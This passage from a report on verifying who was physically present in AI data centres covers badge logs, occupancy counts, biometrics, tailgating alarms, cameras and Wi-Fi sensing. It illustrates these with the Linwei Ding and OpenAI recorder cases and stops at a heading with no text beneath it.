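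Operators can enforce the rule strictly, so that the controller refuses the second entry, or leniently, so that it opens the door and logs a violation. Even under strict enforcement, escape doors have to let people out. Where a door has no exit reader, some systems refuse the same card for a few minutes after each entry. This stops a second person from borrowing the card to enter right away, but not later in the day.

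A verifier may find the violations more useful than the refusals. If the log shows card 4417 entering at 22:03 and again at 01:50, with no exit between, an exit is missing. Most likely the technician walked out behind a colleague who had used his own card. Similarly, two exits with no entry between them mean that an entry is missing. Each violation reveals an unrecorded passage, which can otherwise be hard to find from the log.

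The rule cannot detect someone who never presents a card, so, as *Data Center Access Control* points out, a tailgater generates no violation. Neither does a stranger who follows one employee in and another out.

Strict enforcement also means that staff must sometimes reset cards. If everyone leaves through unlocked doors during a fire drill, the system still lists them as inside and refuses them when they return, so someone has to reset every card. A guard who resets cards each morning for several employees who forgot to badge out may stop asking what happened. The verifier should ask for a record of every reset, including who made it, because a reset removes an inconsistency from the system without explaining it.

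Some operators enforce two-person integrity with a related setting that opens the door only after two authorised cards are read within a few seconds. The log then shows two cards, but one person carrying both would leave the same record as two people.

### Counting the people inside

Door systems with readers on both sides can also estimate how many people are in a room:

people inside = recorded entries − recorded exits

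The count of people inside starts from a time when the number was known, ideally zero, then adds each recorded entry and subtracts each recorded exit. Each unrecorded entry makes the count one too low and each unrecorded exit makes it one too high, so the total error is the number of unrecorded exits minus the number of unrecorded entries.

A hypothetical hall has 600 entries and 600 exits a day and is empty at midnight. The log misses three entries and twelve exits, so it contains 597 entries and 588 exits. Subtracting exits from entries gives a count of nine people in an empty hall. The log has captured 1,185 of 1,200 passages, nearly 99 percent, but the count is still no use for deciding whether anyone has stayed behind. If the same thing happens every day and nobody resets the count, it reaches 270 people after 30 days.

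The operator can't fix this by subtracting nine a day. If people forget their cards independently of one another, the daily error will have a standard deviation of about four (the square root of 3 + 12), and the error in a 30-day total will have one of about 21. Even after subtracting 270, the operator's count could easily be off by 20, when the verifier is looking for one person.

Now suppose a stranger follows one employee in and another out. There are 601 true entries and 601 true exits, of which four entries and thirteen exits are unrecorded. The log still has 597 entries and 588 exits, and the count is still nine, because neither the stranger's entry nor his exit was recorded. While he is inside, the count is one lower than it would be if his entry had been recorded, but nobody will notice because the count is already wrong.

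The common gaps affect the count in different ways. This table assumes that the door has readers on both sides unless it says otherwise.

| What happens | What the log shows | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters with a colleague's card | An ordinary entry, under the wrong name | None |
| Two people enter on one card | One entry | One too low |
| Someone leaves through a door without an exit reader | The door opening, or nothing | One too high |
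| Someone enters with a mechanical key | An alarm, or nothing if the door has no sensor | One too low |
| Someone enters while the controller is down | Nothing | One too low |
| Someone presents a card and then walks away | An entry, if the system counts every release of the lock | One too high |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the hall is empty or that the log is complete. A negative count is clearly wrong, but an incorrect count of nine in a busy hall looks plausible.

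A list of cards is more informative than a total. The operator can pick out each card whose last record is an entry and ask its holder where she is. In the example, if each person forgot the card in only one direction, the list would show twelve cards with an entry but no exit and three with an exit but no entry. The total of nine hides these fifteen missing records. The stranger, who had no card, is in neither group.

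Many operators reset the count to zero every night. If five people are on shift at the time, the count falls to minus five when they go home. An automatic reset also removes the one sign that somebody might have stayed. It is better for guards to search the hall and then set the count to the number of people they find.

The count is most useful soon after such a search. If there are three unrecorded entries a day, spread evenly, an average of about 0.15 would fall in the seventy minutes between a search at 01:00 and the disk's disappearance, so there is roughly an 86 percent chance that nobody entered unrecorded in that time. That figure accounts for people who forget to badge in, but not for a deliberate intruder.

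### Linwei Ding's badge

Badge records misled Google in one of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets. Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the chips in its AI data centers. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accuses him of uploading more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Door records could not have revealed the theft because he took the files over the network, but they did make it easier for him to hide where he was.

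By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own AI company in China without telling Google, and on 24 November he presented it to investors in Beijing. On 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to the Google building where Ding worked. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes the passage of the indictment that gives these dates. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as if he was working from his office.

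Google was already looking into Ding that week because it had noticed another upload on 2 December. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reports that a Google investigator video-called Ding on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning in China. The investigator testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. The badge log showed Ding at work that day. Ding told the investigator he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case.

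Google also had a system for catching this kind of mismatch. According to the US Department of Justice, it collected badge times and the internet addresses of employees' logins in one database, and a login from a different place than the badge entry would trigger an alert. But The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the discrepancy, although his laptop's address should have shown that he was in China.

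The scans were discovered because of a tip. Ding returned to California in late December and resigned on the 26th. Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented a startup in Beijing. Google cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Investigators also checked surveillance footage from the entrance to his building and saw the other employee scanning Ding's badge. The footage from 4 December was by then about 25 days old. A company that kept footage for only two weeks would have lost the footage of all three scans.

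Ding returned to the campus once more the morning after Google suspended his access. The Wire China reports that he entered at 7:30 on a guest badge and repeatedly tried to log in to the network, and that his laptop's logs then showed him deleting thousands of files. A search of the door log for Ding's own badge number would have missed this visit.

The trial revealed that the employee was Ding's intern. She testified that he hadn't told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said that after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023, it was not uncommon for colleagues to swipe badges for one another. She is only one witness, and she had a reason to make her conduct sound ordinary. But when a company uses its door log to check attendance, honest employees do have a reason to lend their badges, which makes the log less reliable for security. People nearby also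 stop finding it suspicious when someone swipes a colleague's badge.

The door system probably detected nothing wrong. Ding's badge was valid, and he was not using it anywhere else, so anti-passback would not have refused it. If the intern also scanned her own badge, the log recorded two people arriving when only one did. A PIN would have helped only if Ding had been unwilling to share it. A fingerprint check would probably have stopped the scheme, but few companies would put one at the front entrance of an ordinary office building. This is a problem for a verifier because some people in such a building may have access to the model weights.

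Prosecutors used the badge scans as evidence of deception and did not charge them as a separate crime. The case began with four counts of trade secret theft and grew in February 2025 to fourteen counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the defence argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Ding had never used or sold them. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation.

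On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven convictions for trade secret theft remained. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined $25,000 according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October 2026, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he was appealing and that the US State Department had imposed sanctions on his business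 network.

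## Counting and identifying people at the door and on camera

Even a fingerprint reading shows only that a technician was at the data hall door. To get evidence of who went in, the operator has to both count and identify people as they go through.

### Vestibules and single-person sensors

An access control vestibule locks one door behind a technician before it opens the next. She presents her card at the outer door, steps into a small space and waits for that door to lock. A sensor checks that she is alone, and a second reader checks her face or fingerprint. The inner door opens only if she passes both checks. Otherwise, she goes back out or waits for a guard. Nobody can join her between the checks, so the count and the identity apply to the same person.

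One type of single-person sensor is a weighing floor, which compares the load with a fixed limit or with the cardholder's weight on file. Another is an overhead depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is below it and uses software to detect the shapes of heads and shoulders. A third type registers each interruption of an infrared beam across an opening, and two beams in a row also give the direction of travel. All of these devices infer the number of people from indirect measurements, so their errors depend on what people bring with them. A technician with a heavy tool case may weigh as much as two people, and boxes on a trolley can confuse a depth camera. False alarms will probably be more common in a data hall than in an office lobby because people carry equipment in and out all day.

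The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires multi-factor authentication and anti-tailgating sensors in the vestibule at every Red Zone entrance. It sets no detection rate for the sensors, so a site could comply with poor ones. The draft also presents vestibules as a way to prevent credential sharing, but people can lend both a card and a PIN, so a vestibule prevents sharing only if a reader or guard also checks the person's body or face.

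Vestibules are slow. If each passage takes 12 seconds, 60 people changing shift need 12 minutes to get through one vestibule, and staff who are late will want a quicker door. Equipment is a bigger problem because a loaded rack doesn't fit in a space built for one person. The hall needs either a wide door with guards or a vestibule large enough for a rack, which could also hold a group of people. If the vestibule admits one person at a time, the first custodian to enter an empty hall is alone until the second gets through, which violates two-person integrity, the draft's rule that two must always be present. A site could solve this with a vestibule that checks for exactly two people.

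### Matching a face or a finger

A biometric reader's software turns a face or fingerprint into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar it is to the template on file. Since the reader accepts any score that reaches its threshold, it can make two kinds of error:

- A **false match** occurs when samples from two different people score at or above the threshold. The false match rate is the share of such comparisons that the reader wrongly accepts.
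- A **false non-match** occurs when two samples from the same person score below it. The false non-match rate is the share of those comparisons that the reader wrongly rejects.

Because the threshold trades one error for the other, a vendor who quotes only one rate has not said how good the reader is.

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face matching, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of stored photographs. In a 2020 test, it compared photos from applications for immigration benefits with photos taken at border crossings. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the best algorithms failed to match two photos of the same person about 0.3 percent of the time. When NIST digitally added masks to the border photos, that rate rose to about 5 percent, and many otherwise competent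 algorithms failed 20 to 50 percent of the time. Algorithms have since improved on these figures, both with and without masks.

At a door with 1,000 entries a day, the 2020 rates would mean about three wrongful rejections if nobody wore a mask and 50 if everyone did. Conditions at a door differ from those in the test, however. NIST measures algorithms on photographs, whereas an operator buys a device with its own camera, installs it in a corridor with particular lighting, and chooses the match threshold. People walk up to it in caps, safety glasses and ear defenders. They can also try again, which reduces rejections but gives an impostor more attempts. The test's false match rate mostly describes strangers who are not trying to pass as anyone else, so it is a poor guide to how often a device would accept a close relative or someone in a deliberate disguise. NIST also found in 2019 that false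 match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. An operator therefore needs to measure error rates at its own doors, with its own staff.

Even a perfect match shows only that the person at the door is the one who enrolled. If a clerk registered someone else's face under a technician's name, the reader would admit that person and log the technician's name each time. The verifier should therefore check how the operator established each person's identity at enrolment and who can replace a stored template.

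Alcatraz AI (2026) sells face readers that also raise tailgating alarms, and claims more than half of the roughly 17 US operators of very large data centers as customers. Its press release gives no error rates, but cites a survey in which 13 percent of Americans admitted sharing a badge, key card or access code. This is consistent with testimony from Linwei Ding's intern that colleagues swiped badges for one another. The company says its readers store no photographs or personal information, yet a senior manager promises customers an auditable record of who touched what, and when. Presumably the reader keeps a template and the existing badge system supplies the name. That is good for employees' privacy, but a verifier who doubts a match from six months ago will have no picture to check unless a separate camera filmed the person at the door.

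### Guards

A guard can count and identify people without a biometric template. NIST's commentary in the SL5 draft allows partly automated vestibules, where a guard controls how many people go in. A guard can also notice things that a biometric reader doesn't measure, such as whether a technician seems frightened of the man beside her, and can ask visitors why they have come.

People recognise familiar faces well, but they are much worse at matching a stranger to a small photograph. A guard who has worked at a site for years may be excellent at identifying regular staff but poor at identifying contractors, the people the operator knows least about. The guard may also wave through a familiar colleague whose permission ended last week, so he or she should check the access list as well as the face.

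Guards' checks also leave weak records. A log entry that a guard "verified" someone looks the same whether he studied her face or was on the phone. A photograph taken at the same moment would let a verifier repeat the check. The daily log will not show how often guards miss an impostor, but auditors can measure this by running covert tests.

### Twenty-two alarms a day

At an ordinary door without a vestibule, a sensor can detect tailgating but can't prevent it. Its value then depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose a door has 2,000 passages a day, two of which involve tailgating. The detector catches 95 percent of tailgating and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary passages. On an average day:

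| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Ordinary passage | 20 | 1,978 | 1,998 |
| Total | 22 | 1,978 | 2,000 |

Only about two of the 22 alarms are real. The detector classifies about 99 percent of passages correctly, but ordinary passages are so common that false alarms outnumber tailgaters ten to one. A guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 91 percent of the time, and would soon have reason to think the detector was useless.

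To review an alarm properly, a guard needs the badge records from that minute and footage that starts before the door opened. She counts the people, identifies anyone who didn't badge in, and checks whether that person was allowed inside. If someone did tailgate, staff have to find that person, and the operator has to add the missing entry to its records. At three minutes each, the 20 false alarms take an hour a day, and the two real ones may take longer.

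An hour or two a day is manageable, but the alarms will come in bursts at shift changes, when the guards are busiest. Reviewing them the next morning would still correct the records, but the tailgater would have had all night inside. The SL5 draft calls for a response to intrusion alarms within five minutes in its highest-risk areas, where protected material lies outside locked containers. It does not apply that limit to tailgating sensors. An operator that applied the limit to those sensors would need a guard free at every busy door.

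Careless review can undo much of the benefit of a good detector. If the guard recognises only 80 percent of the real cases that the detector flags, the combined detection rate falls to 76 percent (0.95 × 0.80), and the operator misses about one tailgater every two days instead of one every ten days.

When staff tailgate less often, a larger share of alarms are false. If they tailgate only twice a month, the same detector produces about 600 false alarms a month and two real ones. At the original door, reducing the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would leave about four alarms a day, half of them real. Raising detection there from 95 to 99 percent would hardly change the number of alarms, but it would cut missed tailgaters from about 37 a year to seven. An operator worried about a single intruder may care more about better detection, even though guards would prefer fewer false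 alarms.

The verifier can check the false alarm rate by watching a sample of flagged passages. Checking the detection rate is much harder. Only about one unflagged passage in 20,000 involves tailgating, so someone could watch thousands without finding any. Checking a vendor's claimed 95 percent detection rate therefore requires having people tailgate on purpose and counting how many the detector catches.

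### What cameras add

Cameras can show who was present, how many people there were, and what they did. On the night the disk disappeared, a camera above the door would probably have quickly shown whether the colleague whose card the reader rejected at 01:57 went in anyway. It would also have shown who went through at 02:21 and whether they were pushing a trolley.

Identifying people on camera takes more detail than counting them. A common rule of thumb is that a viewer needs about 250 pixels per metre to identify a stranger. A camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide can provide that detail across about 15 metres. At that resolution a face is only about 40 pixels wide, and it has to be turned towards the camera. A camera high on a wall may be good enough for counting people but show mostly the tops of their heads. It is therefore better to identify people at the door, where they pass a known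 point one at a time, and to use cameras inside the hall to follow them from there.

Racks taller than a person divide the hall into narrow aisles. An open rack door blocks the view from a camera at the end of an aisle, and a technician working on a machine usually has her back to the camera. Footage may show that she spent four minutes at the right rack but not whether she took out a disk or reseated a cable. A verifier should compare the camera plan with the floor plan and ask to see live pictures, since equipment added after the cameras were installed may block a view that was clear on the drawing.

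Footage can be good evidence that nobody else was in the hall over a short period. If guards searched Hall A at 01:00 and a camera recorded its only door without a break, a verifier can watch all seventy minutes up to the disk's disappearance. If only the technician enters, the footage is far stronger evidence than the badge log.

Whether cameras record "without a break" needs checking, because many systems save space by recording only when software detects movement. If an hour has no footage, reviewers can't tell whether nothing moved or the trigger failed. Continuous recording avoids this problem but takes a lot of storage. 200 cameras recording at 4 megabits per second each produce about 8.6 terabytes a day, or nearly 800 terabytes over the 90 days in RAND's baseline controls. Operators can reduce storage by recording fewer frames or keeping footage for less time, but many thefts take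 longer than a few weeks to come to light. The operator should at least copy the relevant footage as soon as anyone reports an incident, before the system overwrites it.

Those 200 cameras also record 4,800 hours of video every day, most of which nobody watches. Guards see a few screens at a time, and even an attentive guard will miss things when watching many. Cameras therefore mostly help people who already know which door and hour to check. Google's cameras filmed the intern scanning Ding's badge, but investigators looked at the footage only after a tip.

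### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder in one of the company's San Francisco buildings. The case illustrates how much cameras can help and how late that help can come, though it concerns an office and the allegations are unproven.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recording device on 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around 28 September. On 9 October, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked for OpenAI since July 2025 but had no authority to enter that room or attend its meetings.

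Alfozan is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* describes an October hearing at which prosecutors called him a danger to national security and a flight risk, and the judge kept him in jail. By late November prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors said at the same hearing that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. It gives a trial date of 20 January, which the defence wants to postpone.

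Several kinds of evidence connect him to the room, if the prosecutors' account is right:

| Evidence | What it is said to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Office cameras, September | Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions | Whether he went in |
| The recorder | OpenAI says analysis with its own AI models led it to a specific employee | How the analysis did so |
| Camera in the room, 5 October | Alfozan entering and looking behind the television | Who had installed the recorder a week earlier |
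| Unattended bag, 5 October | His wallet and identification beside a similar recorder | Where and when he had used the second device |
| Searches and chatbot prompts | Interest in executives' meeting rooms and in building a recorder | Who typed some of them, since one account was associated with his wife |

The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the conference room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows the installation. Footage from elsewhere in the office is weaker evidence, because someone who works in a building may pass the same room a dozen times in a month on the way to the kitchen. A person's count of passes is stronger evidence if colleagues with no business there passed much less often, so investigators would have to count their passes too.

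OpenAI added a camera to a conference room after it found a listening device there. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* both describe the footage of 5 October and the bag that security staff found later that day. The camera allegedly showed who the engineer was, that he was in a room he was not allowed to enter, and what he did there. It could record this only because he returned after it was installed.

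If the allegations are true, none of the existing measures kept Alfozan out of the conference room. He had a legitimate reason to be in the building, so a check at the front entrance would have let him through, however accurate its face recognition. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but that rule could not physically stop anyone else from entering. The press accounts mention no badge record from the room. If its door had a reader, the log would be an obvious place to look for entries around 28 September. Cameras filmed him nearby throughout the month, but it was apparently a routine check of the room that uncovered the recorder.

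That check may have come weeks after the first recording. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of audio on Alfozan's laptop and accuse him of recording dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. His lawyers say he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive. If the recordings do span three weeks, an installation around 28 September cannot account for all of them, and someone must have been recording at the company well before then without anyone noticing.

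## Using network and radio signals as evidence of presence

Badge readers register people only at doors, and racks hide much of a data hall from its cameras. Network and radio signals can fill part of this gap. A technician's laptop and phone leave traces when they connect, and a verifier can use these network presence signals to infer that she was nearby. But most of these signals come from a device or an account, and either can be active where she isn't.

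| Signal | How finely it locates | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi connection with a login | The area around one access point, often 20 to 30 metres across | A device and an account |
| Wired-port login | One socket, if the cabling plan is right | A device and an account |
| Login at a machine's own console | One machine | An account |
| Internet address or VPN record | A building at best, often only a city | An account and a connection |
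| Bluetooth tag | A few metres | A tag |
| Ultra-wideband tag | Tens of centimetres, with a clear view | A tag |
| Commercial phone-location data | A few metres outdoors, much worse indoors | A phone |
| Wi-Fi sensing | A room or part of one | A body, usually without a name |

### Connection logs and logins

When a laptop joins a company's Wi-Fi, it usually connects to the access point with the strongest signal. If the network uses 802.1X, an authentication standard, the access point passes the request to a server, which checks a password or a certificate stored on the laptop. The server normally logs the time, the account or certificate, the laptop's hardware address and the access point.

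Suppose the log shows the night-shift technician's work phone connected to the access point outside Hall A from 01:52 to 02:14. The signal reaches the near end of the hall, so the phone could have been on either side of the wall, and the technician could have left it on a charger. The end time is also imprecise, because access points often list a silent device as connected for several minutes. If the delay here is five minutes, the phone last transmitted at 02:09, a minute before the disk dropped off the network, so the log doesn't establish that even the phone was there when that happened.

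A wired connection locates a laptop better than a wireless one, because the network switch logs the port and the cabling plan shows which socket the port serves. The plan goes out of date whenever somebody moves a cable without recording it. A login at a server's keyboard should be even stronger evidence of presence, but the log may also show a local login when an administrator types remotely through the server's management controller. Sessions also stay open after people walk away.

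Not every site can tell whose laptop was connected to which network port. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their SL5 draft accepts hardware addresses as well as 802.1X for identifying devices. Because identifying devices is hard at scale, the control also lets organisations cover only some of them. The draft applies the control to AI chips that handle the model weights, not to staff laptops.

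Internet addresses locate people less precisely and are better evidence of absence than of presence. A company's VPN server, which gives staff an encrypted connection from outside, logs the address each person connects from. That address may belong to a hotel or another VPN, but a login from abroad is still a good reason to doubt that the account's owner was in the data hall. Google should have had that doubt when Linwei Ding's laptop connected from abroad.

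### Tags and purchased location data

A Bluetooth tag broadcasts a short message every second or so, and fixed receivers use the signal's strength to estimate the tag's distance. A rack or a person between the tag and a receiver weakens the signal, so the tag seems farther away than it is.

Ultra-wideband tags measure distance by timing a radio pulse, which travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. They work better around metal because of their wide bandwidth. A receiver can separate the direct signal from a reflection only if the two paths differ in length by at least roughly the speed of light divided by the bandwidth. That difference is 60 centimetres at 500 megahertz, a typical ultra-wideband bandwidth, and 15 metres at 20 megahertz, the width of an ordinary Wi-Fi channel. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) calls a 20-megahertz channel insufficient for fine-grained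 sensing indoors. If a rack completely blocks the direct path, though, even an ultra-wideband receiver picks up only reflections and overestimates the distance.

Either kind of tag shows where the tag is, which may not be where the technician is. She can leave it on a desk, or lend it as she could a badge. Building the tag into the badge helps a little, since she needs the badge to open the next door.

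The operator or the developer holds all of these records except commercial phone-location data. Phone apps collect positions, and brokers sell them under an advertising identifier instead of a name, so a regulator or a foreign state could buy them without asking anybody at the site. But if a broker has data for only one phone in twenty, the data will show on average two of the 40 people on a night shift, and a particular technician's absence from it is almost no evidence that they were away. The data is still intrusive, because a phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner.

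### Counting people from their devices

Researchers have often tried to count the people in a building from the devices on its Wi-Fi. *Modeling Classroom Occupancy using Data of WiFi Infrastructure in a University Campus* (2021) reviews several attempts. One team monitored device addresses at routers and access points and came within about 10 percent of the true occupancy of whole buildings. Its errors were unacceptable for single floors and rooms, because the access points' ranges overlap and devices drop on and off the network. Another team used the locations of the access points and reached 86 percent accuracy in offices. In a third study, device counts explained 70 percent of the variation in room occupancy. None of these methods is nearly accurate enough for a verifier to tell whether a room held one extra person.

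Some of these methods also filter their data in a way that a verifier can't copy. One excludes passers-by by dropping anyone who appears in a classroom's log for less than half the semester. The same kind of filter in a data hall would remove intruders, whom a verifier needs to detect.

*Occupancy Estimation Using Low-Cost Wi-Fi Sniffers* (2019) describes a system that works without logins. In four university rooms, it detected probe requests, the short messages that phones send to find a network. It ignored signals below a certain strength to exclude people outside the room, and applied correction factors derived from occasions when the true head count was known. Reported errors ranged from 6 to 11 percent.

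Those percentages make the system seem more accurate than it is, because in three of the four rooms they are exactly the average error divided by the number of seats, rather than the number of people present. In a laboratory with 21 seats, the system was wrong by 2.2 people on average, which gives 10.6 percent. If only four people were in the laboratory, the same error would be more than half of the people there. The paper also gives root-mean-square errors that are smaller than the average errors, which is impossible for a single set of measurements, so its figures are only a rough guide.

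Address randomisation disturbs such counts. Wi-Fi devices used to keep the same hardware address for life, but phones now commonly send temporary random addresses to prevent tracking, so one phone may look like several within an hour. The system therefore learned a separate correction factor for random addresses. In the laboratory it counted twenty of them as one person, while in one classroom it counted each as one person. If it were trained in the laboratory and used in that classroom, it would undercount the people carrying these devices by a factor of twenty.

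An operator with 802.1X logs largely avoids this problem, because the account or certificate stays the same when the device's address changes. Recent amendments to the Wi-Fi standard should widen the operator's advantage over an eavesdropper. According to IEEE (2025), which publishes the standard, the 802.11bh amendment keeps network services working when devices change address, without exposing anyone's presence to third parties. The group behind a later amendment, 802.11bi, told the IETF, which sets internet standards, that it had also discussed address changes during a connection.

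Even with perfect addresses, the number of devices is a poor guide to the number of people. Suppose staff carry an average of two connected devices each, with a standard deviation of one. Ten people then have about twenty devices, give or take three, so dividing by two gives an estimate of ten people, give or take one or two. An eleventh person wouldn't stand out, and would add nothing to the count if he carried no device.

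### Detecting bodies with radio waves

Wi-Fi sensing can detect people who aren't carrying a device. The human body absorbs and reflects radio waves, so a person walking between a transmitter and a receiver changes the received signal.

The crudest method is to measure the strength of the received signal. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* describes this measure as coarse and prone to fading even in a room where nothing moves, because reflections from different surfaces reinforce or cancel one another. A better method uses channel state information. The transmitter sends a signal that the receiver already knows, and the receiver calculates how the room altered it. For each of many narrow frequency bands, the result is a matrix *H* describing how strength and phase changed between each pair of antennas. A person walking past changes *H* from moment to moment, and software can learn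 to recognise the pattern of these changes.

Few Wi-Fi cards let ordinary software read *H*. Since Wi-Fi 5, however, many devices have sent a summary of it over the air. An access point with several antennas can aim its signal at a device, a technique called beamforming, if the device reports how earlier signals arrived. As *Path to Diversity* (2026) explains, the device factorises the matrix:

*H* = *U* Σ *V*\*

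It then sends back only a compressed form of *V*, which gives the best directions to aim, and leaves out the signal strengths, in Σ, and the absolute phase. The reports are therefore bad for judging distance from how much a signal has weakened, but a person moving through the room still changes them. Devices send them unencrypted, so anyone in range can collect them. *Wi-BFI* (Haque, Meneghello and Restuccia, 2023) presented the first tool for decoding them and noted that other researchers had already used such data to recognise activities and fingerprint devices.

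Sensing became part of the Wi-Fi standard with the 802.11bf amendment, published on 26 September 2025 according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks*. The amendment covers licence-free bands between 1 and 7.125 gigahertz and above 45 gigahertz (IEEE, 2025, abstract). *SoK* (2025), a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, distinguishes the amendment's passive mode, which uses ordinary traffic, from its active mode, which sends packets just for measurement. The active mode would suit a hall with little ordinary traffic at night.

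NIST researchers Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues list detecting a user's presence among the applications of Wi-Fi sensing in *IEEE 802.11bf*. But *Wi-Fi* (2025), a survey of the technology's first 25 years, notes that the 802.11bf amendment standardises the format of measurement reports and leaves the sensing algorithms to vendors, so a product can comply with it and still miss people. A verifier should ask for error rates measured in a room like the one being monitored.

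### Identifying people by how they walk

The strongest evidence that beamforming reports can identify people comes from *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The researchers used Wi-Fi to record 197 people walking through a room and obtained usable beamforming data for 161 of them. Each person walked the same path 40 times normally, and fewer times with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. The researchers trained a neural network on 80 percent of the normal walks and tested whether it could identify the person in each of the other 20 percent.

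Using beamforming reports, the neural network identified people correctly 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for guessing. It also reliably recognised people in the other walking styles, which it had not trained on. A receiver in the neighbouring room worked almost as well as the others. The same kind of neural network scored only 82 percent with full channel state information, perhaps because the compression in beamforming reports removes noise.

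The researchers checked whether the network had learned to recognise people or recording sessions. They gave it recordings of the empty room from just before each participant came in, and it matched these to the preceding or following participant only about 2 percent of the time. This rules out the simplest artefact, but the network could still have relied on shoes or clothing. Each person took part for at most an hour, so the training and test walks came from the same visit. Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question, and a verifier would want to know whether the system still recognised someone a month later.

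The test conditions were also favourable. The participants were 23 years old on average, and the researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. When they trained the network on the best-performing receiver and tested it on any other, accuracy fell below 5 percent, so a site that moved its equipment would probably have to record everyone again.

The experiment has a more serious gap as evidence that nobody else was in the hall. The network could only match each person to one of the 161 participants, with no option for "someone else". It would have labeled a stranger as a participant, and at a data center it would label a stranger as an employee.

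There appears to be no published test of Wi-Fi sensing in a working data hall. For the Karlsruhe results to carry over, signals would have to reach every aisle despite the steel racks. *Wi-Fi* reports that accuracy improves with more transmitters and receivers, so each aisle might need its own. The hall would also have to stay much the same, which is doubtful when technicians replace hardware daily, open rack doors and leave trolleys about. Todt and colleagues did not test the effect of moving objects. The software would have to tell apart two people in one aisle and detect a technician who stands still at a rack for ten minutes.

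Detecting a person in a hall that is meant to be empty should be much easier. Sensing could supplement a guard's search, because it may cover aisles that the cameras can't see. The operator would first have to measure how often it misses a motionless person and how often a fan or a swinging rack door triggers a false alarm.

### Where wireless devices are banned

A verifier will have almost none of these signals in the rooms that matter most. The SL5 draft requires all equipment in its Red Zones to be hardwired, with "no wireless devices permitted". That excludes the technician's phone, a tag in her badge and the access points that Wi-Fi sensing needs. The zones also have radio shielding, so an access point in the corridor should detect almost nothing inside them. If she leaves her phone in a locker by the entrance, its records show at most that the phone came to the building.

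Better presence records would hardly justify lifting the ban, which has good reasons behind it. A wireless device can be used to send stolen data out of the facility. It can also pick up stray signals from nearby computers and retransmit them, a danger noted in US Defense Department rules reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013). Another of those rules required a computer's built-in radio to be removed before the computer handled classified information (STIG Viewer, 2013).

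Wired signals are still available. A login at a workstation in the zone can place an account at a particular desk, and the draft requires motion detectors inside the zone as well as sensors at its entrances. But a cleaner doesn't log in, and neither does someone who only wants to pull out a disk. A motion detector is useful when the room should be empty, but it can't reveal a third person when two custodians are already at work there.

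A site can also listen for transmissions that should not be there. Bastille (2026), which sells equipment for this, says such systems find rogue devices, unauthorised access points and attempts to send data out by radio. Guards need to know which devices are allowed, and US defence rules on cyber.trackr.live call for a list of each wireless device's model, serial number, location and assigned user. The list should be empty for a Red Zone, which makes the check simple. The shielding also helps by keeping out most signals from phones in the car park.

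A transmission from inside a Red Zone is good evidence of a forbidden device, but it doesn't show who brought the device in. A lack of transmissions doesn't show that the room is empty, because someone who follows the rules transmits nothing. It also doesn't rule out a hidden recorder that stores sound without transmitting it.

### Privacy law and workers' objections

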